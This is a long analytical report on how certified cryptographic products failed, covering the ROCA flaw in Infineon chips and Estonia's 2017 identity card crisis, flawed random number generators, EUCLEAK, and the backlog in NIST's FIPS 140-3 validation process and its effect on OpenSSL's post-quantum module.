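OpenSSL had a similar accident in 2007. A coding error in the self-test of its validated module kept the generator from ever collecting a fresh seed. The generator continued to use the key and seed from the last self-test, and its only new input was the date and time. The ordinary version of OpenSSL did not have this error. In *Flaws in OpenSSL FIPS Object Module*, Duchovni (2007) thought such mistakes were to be expected. A laboratory can check a generator's output only if the generator is predictable during the test, so the vendor has to add code that makes it predictable. The laboratory then tests that mode and can easily miss a failure in normal use.

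OpenSSL's version of Dual_EC_DRBG passed the official algorithm tests several hundred times, even though a bug prevented it from running at all in normal use. Marquess concluded that nobody had ever used it.

### Withdrawn algorithms and tests of entropy

NIST eventually withdrew both generators. It began to phase out X9.31 in January 2011, apparently without giving a reason, and removed it from the approved list five years later. It advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG as soon as the press reports appeared in September 2013, and announced the following April that it had removed the generator from the draft of the revised standard (NIST, 2014).

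Withdrawing a bad algorithm prevents new validations that use it, but the process can be slow. NIST published better generators in 2006, yet X9.31 still accounted for 47 percent of the generator certificates that Cohney and colleagues counted for 2008 to 2016. They suspect that NIST saw little reason to correct a standard it was about to drop, while vendors went on using it as written. Withdrawal also does nothing to devices already in use. Fortinet dropped X9.31 from its next major version in 2012, but thousands of devices were still running the old version in 2017. Similarly, a 2016 policy that ends FIPS 140-2 validations after five years changes what agencies may buy but leaves old devices running.

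NIST also added **entropy validation**, a separate check of the physical source that supplies a module's randomness. Its guidance on this was still a draft in April 2014, but by 2025 it was issuing the entropy certificates that network devices need in the US Common Criteria scheme. This check addresses a real problem. In 2013, for example, researchers cracked 184 keys from a sample of about two million made by Taiwanese identity cards, and suspected a faulty hardware generator. But it would probably not have caught any of the failures above:

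| Failure | Why a good entropy source would not have helped |
|---|---|
| IBM 4758 | The attack used the CCA's commands and did not need to predict any random numbers |
| X9.31 with a fixed key | The attacker recovers V from the output, however randomly the device chose its first value |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | Someone who knows d can recover the generator's state from its output, whatever the seed |
| YubiKey FIPS | The predictable data was already in memory when the device needed random values |
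| OpenSSL in 2007 | The generator never collected a fresh seed |

NIST told Cohney and colleagues that it was moving to automated testing and wanted vendors to take full responsibility for their products' security. Automation addresses the conflict of interest by reducing the laboratory's influence over the result. However, a generator with a fixed key passes an algorithm test, as did OpenSSL's unusable version of Dual_EC_DRBG. Automated tests would help with such flaws mainly if they left reviewers more time to read the security policies.

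Cohney and colleagues consider the remaining approved generators sounder, but warn that one of them, CTR_DRBG, could fail in much the same way as X9.31. It also relies on a cipher key, which it is supposed to replace regularly. If a vendor's code skipped the replacement, an attacker who learned the key could recover the generator's state. The output would still look random, and the error might not appear in test mode, so someone would have to examine the code to find it.

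## Infineon chips and the Estonian identity card

Security chips from the German company Infineon produced breakable encryption keys for at least five years. The flaw was in a software library on the chips, dating from 2012 or earlier, that turned random numbers into keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature. Nobody found fault with the chips' random number generator. Nemec, Sys and colleagues published the details in October 2017 in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, whose title gave the flaw its usual name, ROCA. Products that contained the library held Common Criteria certificates at EAL5+ and FIPS 140-2 validations. They included passports, login tokens, laptops and the identity cards of more than half of Estonia's population.

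### How the library built its primes

An RSA key starts with two large secret prime numbers, p and q. Their product, N, is public, and the key is safe as long as nobody can work out p and q from N. To find a prime, a device usually picks a random number of the right length, tests whether it is prime, and tries again if it is not. This takes a long time on a smart card. Infineon's library built its candidates from a formula instead, probably to save time:

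p = k × M + (65537<sup>a</sup> mod M)

Here k and a are random, and "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. M is the product of at least the first few dozen primes (2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and so on), and the library used a fixed M for each range of key sizes. Because 65537 shares no factor with M, the result is never divisible by any of those primes, so the library wasted no time on candidates with small factors.

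The formula also rules out most primes. Suppose M were only 210, or 2 × 3 × 5 × 7. Primes above 7 can leave 48 remainders when divided by 210, but the powers of 65537 leave only 12 of them (17, 79, 83 and so on). The library would therefore miss about three-quarters of the possible primes.

With the real values of M, the loss was far greater. In a 512-bit key, each prime has 256 bits. M takes up 219 of these, which leaves 37 for k, and the choice of a adds 62, so each prime contains 99 bits of randomness instead of nearly 256. Similarly, a prime in a 2048-bit key has about 309 bits of randomness out of 1,024. Both are still far too many to guess, and the danger came from how much an attacker knew about the form of the prime.

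Nemec and colleagues point out that an earlier method for smart cards, published by Joye and Paillier, looks similar but uses a random number where Infineon used 65537. Joye and Paillier's method does not have this flaw.

### From the formula to the factors

The cryptographer Don Coppersmith showed in the 1990s that anyone who knows half the bits of one prime can calculate the rest. Knowing the prime's remainder after division by a large number works too. An attacker who guesses *a* correctly knows the remainder after division by *M*. For a 2048-bit key, this is equivalent to knowing 971 bits of the prime, and Coppersmith's method needs only 512. But the attacker would have about 2<sup>255</sup> values of *a* to try.

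Nemec and colleagues made the attack practical by replacing M with a smaller number that divides it, which discarded information they did not need. The primes still fit the formula, but the powers of 65537 start repeating much sooner, so there are fewer values to guess. For a 2048-bit key they chose a divisor of about 553 bits, which left at most 21 billion guesses. Each guess took about a fifth of a second.

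| Key size | Most guesses needed | Longest time on one processor core | Highest cost on rented computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 2<sup>19</sup> | 1.9 hours | $0.06 |
| 1024 bits | 2<sup>29</sup> | 97 days | $76 |
| 2048 bits | 2<sup>34</sup> | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 3072 bits | 2<sup>99</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> years | $8 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 4096 bits | 2<sup>55</sup> | 1.3 billion years | $366 billion |

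Breaking an average key takes half as long. Attackers can also divide the guesses among many computers, so 1,000 cores would break any 2048-bit key, the size on Estonian cards, within about 51 days. Keys of 4096 bits are weaker than keys of 3072 bits because the library switched to a larger M at 4096 bits. It used the same M for 2048-bit and 3072-bit keys, so an attacker has much less information to spare on a 3072-bit key.

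The researchers broke randomly chosen 512-bit and 1024-bit keys. Breaking random 2048-bit keys would have cost too much, so they generated 137,000 on a card and broke the 24 that they knew would need the least work. The figure of 141 years is therefore an extrapolation, but it is based on the measured time per guess and a known number of guesses.

The formula also leaves a fingerprint in the public key, because N, too, has a remainder that is a power of 65537. A laptop can check this in microseconds, and the chance that an unrelated 512-bit key passes is about 1 in 2<sup>154</sup>. The check helped owners find their weak keys, but it would also have helped attackers choose victims. The researchers found the fingerprint in 55 percent of the keys they sampled from Estonian citizens' cards, and in every key from the country's e-residents, foreigners with an Estonian digital identity. They also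 found it in 10 of 41 laptops, but none of 13 payment cards.

### What the laboratories had to work with

EAL5 requires resistance to an attacker of moderate strength, and the plus sign in EAL5+ usually means that the maker of a smart card chip has raised this to high. Evaluators are then supposed to consider experts with expensive equipment and plenty of time. An attacker exploiting ROCA needs a public key and some rented computers, but doesn't need physical access to the card.

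Part of the explanation may be that the laboratories were looking for side-channel and fault attacks, and tests for those would not expose a bad formula for primes. In a side-channel attack, the attacker learns a key from a chip's timing, power use or radiation. In a fault attack, the attacker disturbs the chip, for example with a laser, so that it makes a revealing mistake. Both are among the main threats to smart cards, and product developers had good reason to use Infineon's library because it included protection against them.

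The laboratories may also not have seen the formula. According to Nemec and colleagues, Infineon supplied the library for certification only as compiled code, without the source code. This is surprising for EAL5+, since evaluators normally get at least some source code from EAL4 upwards. Švenda (2025), one of the ROCA researchers, says in the talk *Breaking the Estonian ID card revisited* that laboratories have some inside knowledge of the products they test but lack time.

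Missing source code is only a partial excuse, because the researchers did not have it either. They had collected more than 60 million keys from 22 software libraries and 16 types of smart card, to see whether they could tell from a key which product had made it. Infineon's primes stood out because their remainders, when divided by small numbers, were unevenly distributed. A laboratory could have run that test on a single card, but it would have needed a reason to suspect the primes. The researchers came across the pattern by comparing many products, which is not part of an evaluation.

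Švenda adds that laboratories must balance a tough analysis against keeping the vendor as a customer. The payment terminal case involved the same conflict of interest, but nobody has shown that a laboratory noticed the Infineon flaw and kept quiet, or that a stricter one would have found it.

### A warning without Infineon's name

The researchers told Infineon in early February 2017, and the company began notifying affected customers. Estonia bought finished cards from Gemalto, which put Infineon's chips in them. *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020), a thesis based on interviews with 41 Estonian experts, describes how both official routes for a warning, through the suppliers and through European governments, failed.

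Notification through governments nearly worked. On 20 June an Austrian e-health provider reported the problem in a memo sent to all EU members. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs what a reader could have learned from the memo, which named two versions of CardOS, a smart card operating system, and mentioned a weakness in a cryptographic library that affected RSA keys. The only company it named was the integrator that had built the product on Infineon's chip. Estonian officials saw nothing in it that concerned their own cards. According to the thesis, Infineon's representative in Estonia also denied in June that the Austrian problem had anything to do with Estonia's chips.

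Gemalto said that it had warned two Estonian authorities on 15 June. ERR News' *Ratas* reports that the prime minister, Jüri Ratas, denied that Estonia had received any such notice, then or earlier. Estonia later took legal action against the company. Some of the experts in the thesis speculated that the suppliers considered Estonia too small a client to bother with, and others that the suppliers wanted to keep the flaw quiet.

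The researchers' warning got through on 30 August, when they reached Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) through personal contacts. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) attributes the failure of the official routes partly to their design. They were meant for incidents that had already caused harm, and nobody had yet broken into a card.

### Estonia suspends 760,000 cards

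Estonians use their identity cards to log in to thousands of public and private services, sign contracts and vote online. An attacker who worked out a card's private key could have done all of this in the owner's name. Cancelling the affected cards at once would also have been dangerous, because some doctors had no other way to open medical records.

RIA announced the flaw on 5 September, and its *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017) called the risk theoretical. The government restricted access to its database of public keys, a sensible step because the attack starts from the public key. Local elections were due in October. About 35 percent of Estonian voters voted online, according to Schneier's *Security Flaw in Estonian National ID Card*, and some politicians wanted to postpone the elections. The cards were still valid when the vote took place.

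On most devices with the flaw, nobody could repair the library, because it was in read-only memory. Estonia was lucky in that its cards contained other cryptographic libraries as well, and it had already built a system for updating cards over the Internet. RIA and its contractors used this to switch the cards from RSA to elliptic curve cryptography, a different kind of algorithm. RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) gives the dates:

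- **25 October:** RIA released the update.
- **31 October:** Large-scale updating began and immediately ran into technical problems.
- **3 November:** The police suspended the digital certificates on 760,000 cards, which stopped owners from using them online until they updated.
- **8 December:** About 330,000 of the suspended cards had the update.
- **1 April 2018:** The date set for permanently revoking the certificates on the rest.

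These certificates are electronic records that link a key to a person, and are unrelated to Common Criteria certificates. Documents signed earlier remained valid because Estonian signatures carry a time stamp. Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* explains that the time stamps let owners prove they had signed before the flaw became public.

Other countries had fewer options. IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president* reports that Spain deactivated the certificates on identity cards issued since April 2015, possibly more than 17 million. Providers across the EU revoked about 18 million certificates, according to *Annual Report Trust Services Security Incidents 2017* (2018) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA knew of no attack beyond the researchers' demonstrations. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because an attacker can break a key without leaving any trace on the card.

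### Tracing a flaw from one certificate to another

The public certification documents contained much of what the Austrian memo left out. A smart card's documents usually cite the certificate of the chip inside, and the chip's documents may name the version of its cryptographic library. Janovsky and colleagues wrote software, also called sec-certs, that collects these references from all Common Criteria certificates. They used it to test whether Estonia could have found the link in June:

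1. The two CardOS products in the memo each have a German certificate.
2. Those certificates refer to two more, both for versions of an Infineon chip called the M7892. Their titles mention an optional RSA library, version 1.02.013.
3. More than 100 other certificates refer to these two chip certificates, but the one for Estonia's card is not among them. The Estonian card used a different Infineon chip with the same library.
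4. A search that starts from every chip with library version 1.02.013 does lead to the Estonian card.

An official who only followed the references would have missed the connection. The official also had to realise that the products shared a library, and the memo's mention of a weakness in a library was a hint. Janovsky and colleagues consider this a simple step for an expert, and they are probably right. But they already knew the answer, which they admit made the search easier, and the software they used did not exist in 2017.

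References between certificates were more useful once the flaw was public. The entry for ROCA in the US National Vulnerability Database gave the library's version but at first mentioned only the security chips in computers, not smart cards. A search for that version, "1.02.013", on the official Common Criteria site finds 32 certificates. The researchers' software matched 16 certificates to the database entry directly and found 119 more that refer to those 16. Some of the 135 products may not have been vulnerable, because a certificate can refer to another for reasons other than using the product, and some card makers bought Infineon's chip but wrote their own RSA code. The list is mainly useful to governments and buyers for identifying which suppliers to ask about the flaw.

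### Minerva, TPM-Fail and Titan

The next three well-known flaws in certified chips were side channels. All of them affected ECDSA signatures.

**Minerva** (2019) was a timing leak in several software libraries and in the Athena IDProtect, a smart card with both Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certificates. The company Athena no longer existed when Jančár, Švenda and colleagues found the leak, so they used the certificates to trace it to a library from the chip maker Atmel (*Analyzing the security certifications landscape*, 2022).

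TPM-Fail (2019) was a timing leak in computer security chips, including a certified one from STMicroelectronics. The TPM-Fail paper named one affected Common Criteria certificate, and Janovsky and colleagues later found six that matched the vulnerable versions.

The Titan flaw (2021) was an electromagnetic leak in an NXP chip inside Google's Titan security key. The security company NinjaLab used public certification reports to find similar NXP cards that were easier to practise on. The references in these reports that help defenders trace a flaw can therefore also help attackers.

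### EUCLEAK

In 2024 NinjaLab found another leak in Infineon's cryptographic library, this time in its ECDSA code, and demonstrated it on the YubiKey 5 login token. The flaw, called EUCLEAK, appears in Švenda's list of publicly reported flaws in cryptographic hardware.

The leak exposed the secret number behind each ECDSA signature, as the YubiKey FIPS flaw had. The library computes the number's inverse, and the time this took gave away information about the number. NinjaLab held a probe near the chip, recorded its radiation during a series of signatures, and recovered the token's private key, which would let a thief make a working copy of the token. The thief would first have to get hold of the token, open it and measure it for several minutes with specialised equipment. For most users this is a much smaller risk than ROCA, but it is the more embarrassing failure for a chip sold on its resistance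 to well-equipped attackers, because smart card laboratories test for this kind of attack.

NinjaLab reported that the leak had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. If each evaluation had an independent 5 percent chance of finding the leak, the chance that all 80 would miss it is 0.95<sup>80</sup>, or less than 2 percent. Either the chance was far below 5 percent, or most of the evaluations did not examine this code afresh. The second explanation is probably at least partly true, since the evaluators of a card can rely on the certificate of the chip inside, and the evaluation of a new chip version can build on earlier ones.

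### How much the evaluators could have known

In the evaluators' defence, the ROCA attack was new. Nemec and colleagues knew of only one earlier case of Coppersmith's method being used to break real RSA keys, and they had to extend the method before it worked on Infineon's. An evaluator in 2012 could have seen that the primes were less random than they should be, but would have had trouble showing that anyone could exploit the weakness.

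The chips also withstood much of what laboratories test for. The ROCA researchers could not extract the library from the chip and knew of no weakness in how Infineon's devices used keys generated safely elsewhere. In the Titan case, NinjaLab turned to similar cards because attacking a protected commercial chip directly is usually very hard. Švenda, a critic of the system's secrecy, agrees that vendors, laboratories and governments have done a lot to raise the basic level of security.

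Public lists of flaws are also unfair to the laboratories, because they include flaws the laboratories missed but almost none of the ones they caught. Academics and small security companies, who want publications or publicity, have found most of the published flaws in cryptographic hardware. But a laboratory that finds a flaw before certification reports it in confidence, and the vendor fixes it.

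The defence is weaker for the side channels. Researchers have known since 1996 that a chip's timing can reveal its keys. In the case of Minerva, Atmel's Security Target described a secure set of functions and a fast set, and stated that the fast set had no protection against certain side-channel attacks. The card's developers probably used the fast set by mistake. The evaluators could have caught this without any new research by checking which functions the card called.

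### What happened to the certificates

Governments revoked millions of people's digital certificates because of ROCA, but it is much harder to find out what happened to the products' Common Criteria certificates. As Janovsky and colleagues complain, the official list omits the reason a certificate ended, so a buyer cannot tell whether a scheme withdrew it over a flaw or it expired. They recommend that schemes publish the reason, because the vendor may not want to.

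Certification also made it harder to replace the flawed products. Estonia decided against a completely new means of authentication partly because European certification would have taken too long. When the EUCLEAK attack became public, Infineon had a corrected library, but as far as NinjaLab knew, it had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation.

One of the experts in Valtna-Dvořák's thesis said that no other country asked about the technical details of Estonia's own update, during the crisis or afterwards. The expert thought that under the older agreement, by which European countries recognise one another's high-level certificates, other countries would have asked who had tested the update and how.

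Outsiders still cannot check such cards for themselves. In 2025 Švenda considered what it would take to examine a newer Estonian card. The design files and source code were secret, and sample cards were available, if at all, only to people who signed an agreement not to publish their findings.

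## OpenSSL and the wait for FIPS 140-3 validation

Infineon had corrected its cryptographic library before it had a certificate for the new version. Users of OpenSSL, the open-source library, faced a similar wait for the validation of new algorithms. Version 3.5, released on 8 April 2025, was the first with algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, which may one day break RSA and elliptic curve cryptography (OpenSSL, 2025). Of the new algorithms, ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA make digital signatures. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, dates OpenSSL's FIPS 140-3 certificate to November 2026, about 19 months after the release.

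Companies outside regulated fields could use the algorithms from the first day. US federal agencies need validated cryptography, so they have to wait for a validated module that includes the new algorithms. They have until 2031 to change over, according to *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026). *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) identifies the existing NIST standards that products will have to abandon.

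### Six months to the queue, thirteen months in it

OpenSSL had arranged its testing early, announcing an agreement with the laboratory Lightship Security in September 2024 (OpenSSL, 2024). On 9 October 2025, six months after the release, OpenSSL (2025) announced that the two had submitted version 3.5.4 to the CMVP. The certificate took another 13 months.

Testing was probably a small part of the wait. Lawlor (2025), the head of Lightship, estimates in the talk *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* that testing a typical level 1 module takes two to four months.

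OpenSSL's previous module, version 3.1.2, had waited slightly longer. OpenSSL submitted it on 29 December 2023 (OpenSSL, 2024) and announced its validation on 11 March 2025, more than 14 months later (OpenSSL, 2025). By November 2026, OpenSSL had released versions 3.6 and 4.0, and almost a third of the five-year support period for version 3.5 had passed.

### The stages of a validation

NIST's *Modules In Process* defines the stages and who has to act at each one:

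1. **Implementation under test.** The laboratory has a contract with the vendor, holds the module and its documents, and runs the tests.
2. **Cost recovery.** The laboratory has finished testing and sent the CMVP its documents, with a signed letter that recommends validation. For submissions that require a fee, nothing more happens until NIST receives it.
3. **Pending resubmission.** CMVP staff make a first, targeted check, and the laboratory corrects any problems they find.
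4. **Pending review.** The module has reviewers, but they have not started work on it.
5. **Review.** The reviewers read the submission and combine their comments.
6. **Coordination.** The laboratory answers the comments, with more tests or documents if necessary, and the reviewers check the answers.
7. **Finalization.** The CMVP and the laboratory make a last check, after which the CMVP assigns a number and publishes the certificate.

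Processing the fee can hold up a module. When the US government partly shut down on 1 October 2025, the CMVP's reviewers kept working, but according to Lawlor the administrative staff who handle fees did not. OpenSSL announced its submission eight days later, so it may have lost some time at this stage.

Most of the delay came from waiting for a reviewer. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Amazon module and another for an Intel module show how long each spent at every stage after entering the queue in mid-2025:

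| Stage | Amazon module | Intel module |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for review | 329 days | 250 days |
| Review | 25 days | 50 days |
| Laboratory answers comments | 9 days | 40 days |
| CMVP checks the answers | 14 days | 1 day |
| Total | 377 days | 341 days |

Two modules are a small sample, but in both cases the CMVP could have cut the total time by more than two-thirds without shortening the review.

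### The early backlog and interim validation

The CMVP opened FIPS 140-3 validation in September 2020, and in June 2022 NIST warned of a "significant backlog". *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, by Corsec, a company that helps vendors through certification, reports only 19 completed validations under the new standard by early 2024. The average wait rose from 647 days in October 2023 to 728 in May 2024. Modules under the older FIPS 140-2 took about 400 days.

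On 21 February 2024 the CMVP proposed a shortcut for modules submitted before January 2024. It would issue a provisional certificate, later renamed an **interim validation**, after a lighter review. The CMVP described the approach as "trust but verify", which meant relying more on the laboratories' work. An interim certificate would last two years instead of five, and agencies could refuse products that had one. After several rounds of industry comments, the CMVP began processing requests in June 2024.

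*Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*, from the laboratory company atsec, attributes "reduced assurance" to less rigorous review of modules validated this way. OpenSSL submitted its 3.1 module three days before the cut-off, so the module qualified for interim validation. Its certificate runs for the full five years, however, so OpenSSL apparently preferred to wait for a normal review.

The two laboratories disagree about how much the shortcut helped. atsec said in late 2024 that the queue was much improved, while Lawlor said a year later that the measures had not significantly reduced waiting times. Both could be right if interim certificates cleared many old submissions but the CMVP still had too few reviewers for the new ones.

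### Queue length and completions

In September 2025 the CMVP had 236 modules in process, and laboratories were testing another 243 that would join the queue later. It had issued seven certificates in August and September combined. Lawlor estimated the CMVP's staff at about 15 people and described the situation as "growing program – shrinking resources".

The CMVP planned to catch up by doing focused reviews of some modules, such as level 1 software. According to Lawlor, it aimed for a six-month queue by the end of 2025 and no queue by mid-2026.

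sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) shows that the list of modules in process had 244 entries on 24 July 2026, more than it had ten months earlier. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process* shows 196 on 22 August. By 24 November, NIST's official list had fallen to 182.

A simple formula turns such counts into an estimate of the waiting time:

waiting time ≈ modules in process / certificates issued per month

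Judging by certificate numbers, the CMVP has recently issued roughly 53 certificates a month. sec-certs' *Oracle Linux 9 OpenSSL FIPS Provider* dates certificate 5294 to 1 June 2026. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) lists certificate 5581, for a module used by Go programs, as valid until 12 November 2031, so the CMVP probably issued it in mid-November 2026. The numbers rose by 287 in the roughly five and a half months between those dates.

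| | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Modules in process | 236 | 182 |
| Certificates per month | 3.5 | about 53 |
| Estimated waiting time | 67 months | 3.4 months |

The formula assumes a constant pace, but the pace changed after September 2025. No one who joined the queue that autumn had to wait five and a half years, and OpenSSL waited 13 months. August and September 2025 may also have been unusually slow.

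The estimate for 2026 is probably too low for a new module, because some certificates need little review, for instance when a company puts its own name on another company's validated module. Certificate 5294 may be one of these, since it expires in August 2029 and so lasts much less than the usual five years. The estimate can be checked against a submission by the software company SafeLogic. Archer (2026) reported in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* that SafeLogic had submitted an OpenSSL-compatible module with post-quantum algorithms on 19 May 2026 and expected its certificate by the end of the year. Six months later, on 24 November, the CMVP was still checking the laboratory's answers to its comments.

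Even so, the wait for a reviewer had almost disappeared. NIST's November list shows the status of 174 modules:

| Status | Modules |
|---|---|
| In review | 72 |
| Laboratory answering comments | 50 |
| CMVP checking the answers | 20 |
| Laboratory correcting problems from the first check | 15 |
| Waiting for review | 12 |
| Finalization or fee | 5 |

Eight of the 12 modules waiting for review had been waiting for less than a month. The other four, all from the memory maker SK hynix, had been waiting for 11 to 15 months, and the list does not include a reason. In 65 cases the laboratory had to take the next step, so more government reviewers would not have sped it up.

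On 28 November, NIST listed another 226 modules still under test, with some entries dating from March 2024. It calls this list a marketing service for vendors and does not know when the laboratories will submit their reports.

### FIPS 140-2 certificates become historical

On 21 September 2026 the CMVP moved all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to its historical list, although the code in the certified modules had not changed. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) describes the move as affecting both purchasing and existing systems. Under NIST's rules, agencies may keep using modules on this list in existing systems but not in new ones.

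The deadline passed before OpenSSL received a certificate for a module with post-quantum algorithms. Two of its three existing certificates were for FIPS 140-2 and moved to historical status. For about two months, a new federal system that used OpenSSL's own validated module had to use version 3.1.2, which predates those algorithms.

In *OpenSSL and PQC/FIPS support*, posted to OpenSSL's mailing list in April 2026, Chidambaram asked how to add post-quantum algorithms to an application that was also moving from FIPS 140-2 to 140-3. Chidambaram planned to combine OpenSSL 3.5 with the validated 3.1.2 module. That combination works, but any post-quantum operations would run in the unvalidated part of OpenSSL.

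### Twenty-three post-quantum modules

Buyers had few alternatives. In December 2026, Hurst's database of FIPS 140-3 certificates contained 854 certificates, of which 23 covered ML-KEM or ML-DSA. Seventeen of these were for software and six for hardware security modules, which protect keys as the IBM 4758 did. Twenty-two covered ML-KEM but only 14 covered ML-DSA, so buyers had less choice for signatures than for agreeing on keys. Eight of the ML-DSA certificates were for software, and the CMVP had issued six of those in November.

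OpenSSL's certificate does not immediately help an agency that bought a product containing OpenSSL. The manufacturer may have built the library into the program, so that updating OpenSSL on the computer does not change the product. The agency has to wait until the manufacturer adopts the validated module, makes the new operations available and tests them. Hurst also notes that a program may contain several copies of OpenSSL, and only the manufacturer may know what each copy does.

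A manufacturer that wants a certificate in its own name can reuse OpenSSL's validation if it leaves the module unchanged. To add an operating system or processor to the tested environments, it must make a separate submission to the CMVP. Many users therefore wait at least the 19 months, and how much longer depends on their suppliers.

### A security patch for a validated module

A certificate covers a particular version of a module, so after a security fix the operator may have to choose between keeping the validated version with its known flaw and installing the corrected version without validation. An agency that must use validated cryptography breaks the rules if it installs the corrected version.

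This problem does not arise for most flaws in OpenSSL, because OpenSSL keeps its validated cryptography in a separate component, the FIPS provider, and operators can update everything around it. OpenSSL (2025) said that the 3.1.2 provider would work with all versions of the library from 3.0 to 3.5. OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* lists 57 flaws found after the release of 3.1.2. Only six are in provider code, and one of those affects only the 3.6 provider.

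The remaining five are harder to deal with. OpenSSL had fixed three of them in later versions before the CMVP validated 3.1.2 in March 2025, so the certificate covered a version with known flaws from its first day. OpenSSL suggests ways to avoid most of these flaws without changing the provider:

- **A timing leak in ECDSA signatures.** OpenSSL advises against using the module for these signatures where an attacker could be running software in the same data centre. A customer of a public cloud service cannot easily rule that out.
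- **A possible memory leak in one use of RSA.** The application should first check the other party's public key. But two earlier flaws make one of the suggested checks very slow for some keys, so the application should also reject keys that are too large.
- **A missing check in one type of key exchange.** The application should compare the two sides' parameters before the exchange.

These measures mostly require changes to the application's code. An operator who bought the application as a finished product usually cannot make them.

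Version 3.5 fared better. OpenSSL submitted 3.5.4, then fixed two flaws in the provider in versions 3.5.6 and 3.5.7 during the review. The final certificate covers 3.5.9, so OpenSSL evidently replaced the version under review. The changes may have lengthened the review, but users received a module without those two flaws.

Lawlor advises vendors to draw the smallest usable boundary around a module and says there are "no brownie points" for a larger one. A small boundary speeds up validation and lets the vendor patch more of the code freely, but it also leaves more code unexamined, as the banks that used the IBM 4758 discovered.

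### Routes for updating a certificate

The CMVP has several shorter procedures for changes to validated modules. Corsec names one for published vulnerabilities (CVE, after the public catalogue of flaws) and one for changes that do not affect security (NSRL). Both still require the vendor to work through a laboratory and wait for the CMVP. Lawlor recommends that vendors plan for such fixes over a certificate's five years, which means budgeting for more than one submission.

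The vendor or user can sometimes declare, without new laboratory tests, that the module still works correctly in a new operating environment. Hurst warns that the module is then outside the tested configuration, even if the declaration meets the CMVP's conditions.

Common Criteria has a similar procedure called assurance maintenance. The vendor writes an impact analysis that describes each change since the evaluation and its effect on the certified security functions. If the certification body agrees that the changes are minor, it extends the certificate to the new version, usually without a new evaluation by the laboratory. Major changes require a re-evaluation, in which the laboratory can reuse earlier results that still apply.

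Deciding whether a change is minor or major takes judgement. A one-line fix may affect how the product checks every password. The vendor describes the change first and has a financial reason to call it minor, so the certification body needs enough expertise to disagree. The newer European scheme has its own rules for patches.

Both procedures leave a gap between the release of a patch and its approval. For a firewall under attack, even a few weeks may be too long. Patel's complaint that customers must choose between a secure device and a certified one therefore applies to both schemes.

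### Automated validation

NIST has been trying to reduce the paperwork since before the recent speed-up. In an April draft guide, NIST (2026) conceded that reviews had struggled to keep pace with the number of modules and with faster software releases. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026), who include staff from NIST, atsec and the vendors Cisco and Amazon, describe the resulting project in a status report. Companies whose submissions the system will check are therefore helping to design it, which is hard to avoid because they know best what evidence they can produce.

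NIST already tests algorithms automatically, using a server that sends a module inputs and compares the outputs with the correct answers. The new project extends automation to the rest of the submission. Laboratories would send their evidence in a standard format, and software would check it against the rules and help manage the rounds of comments. In atsec's *Embracing ACMVP at a Crossroads*, one participant says the aims are uniform and complete evidence.

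Such a system could catch a missing document or a contradiction between two forms, which would spare reviewers and laboratories some rounds of comments. It could not examine tamper seals, and hardware modules at levels 2 to 4 still need physical tests. People would also have to review source code and judge whether a vendor's explanation of its randomness is convincing.

Automation probably explains little of the speed-up so far. In October 2025 Lawlor described the system as a prototype. atsec's *Updates on the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Program at ICMC 2026* mentions a demonstration server that opened in 2025 and a talk planned for April 2026 on how to put the system into use.

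### Faster or shallower?

The CMVP may have become faster by reading less. It did so openly for interim validations, and its focused reviews were also meant to save time. The staffing figures make this plausible. Fifteen people working 20 days a month have 300 working days between them, which at 53 certificates a month is less than six days per certificate, even if they only review modules. Staffing in 2026 may be different, and certificates for renamed modules need much less than six days. But a pace 15 times that of September 2025 is hard to explain without less work on at least some modules.

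Less work per module does not necessarily reduce security. Reviewers may have stopped correcting document formatting or repeating checks that the laboratory had already done well. They still send many submissions back. On 24 November, 70 of the 174 modules were in the comment stage, although the list does not show whether the comments concerned security problems or paperwork.

The risk is greatest for problems that only a careful reader would notice, such as the fixed X9.31 keys. Reviewers missed those before the CMVP began using these shortcuts, so slower reviews could also miss such problems. But focused review makes the certificate depend more on the laboratory, which the vendor pays.

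## The European scheme in force since 2025

Since 27 February 2025 the European Union has had a single Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC, which replaces the national schemes of its member states. The vendor still chooses and pays the laboratory. To limit the resulting conflict of interest, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) adds supervision of laboratories and certification bodies. It also gives vendors duties that last as long as the certificate. The EUCC is binding law in every member state, unlike the older European agreement, which rested on cooperation between national agencies.

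### Two assurance levels

An EUCC certificate is either "substantial" or "high". The level depends on the vulnerability analysis, which Common Criteria grades from 1 to 5:

| EUCC level | Grade of vulnerability analysis | Attacker the product must withstand | EALs that normally include this grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 or 2 | Basic at most | EAL1 to EAL3 |
| High | 3 | Enhanced-basic | EAL4 |
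| High | 4 | Moderate | EAL5 |
| High | 5 | High | EAL6 and EAL7 |

This tells buyers more about resistance to attack than an EAL does, but "high" covers a wide range. An operating system at EAL4 and a passport chip built to resist well-equipped experts can both be rated "high". Buyers can tell them apart by the grade of vulnerability analysis, which must appear on the product's label. The regulation also abolishes the plus sign in grades such as "EAL4+", so the certificate must list the added requirements.

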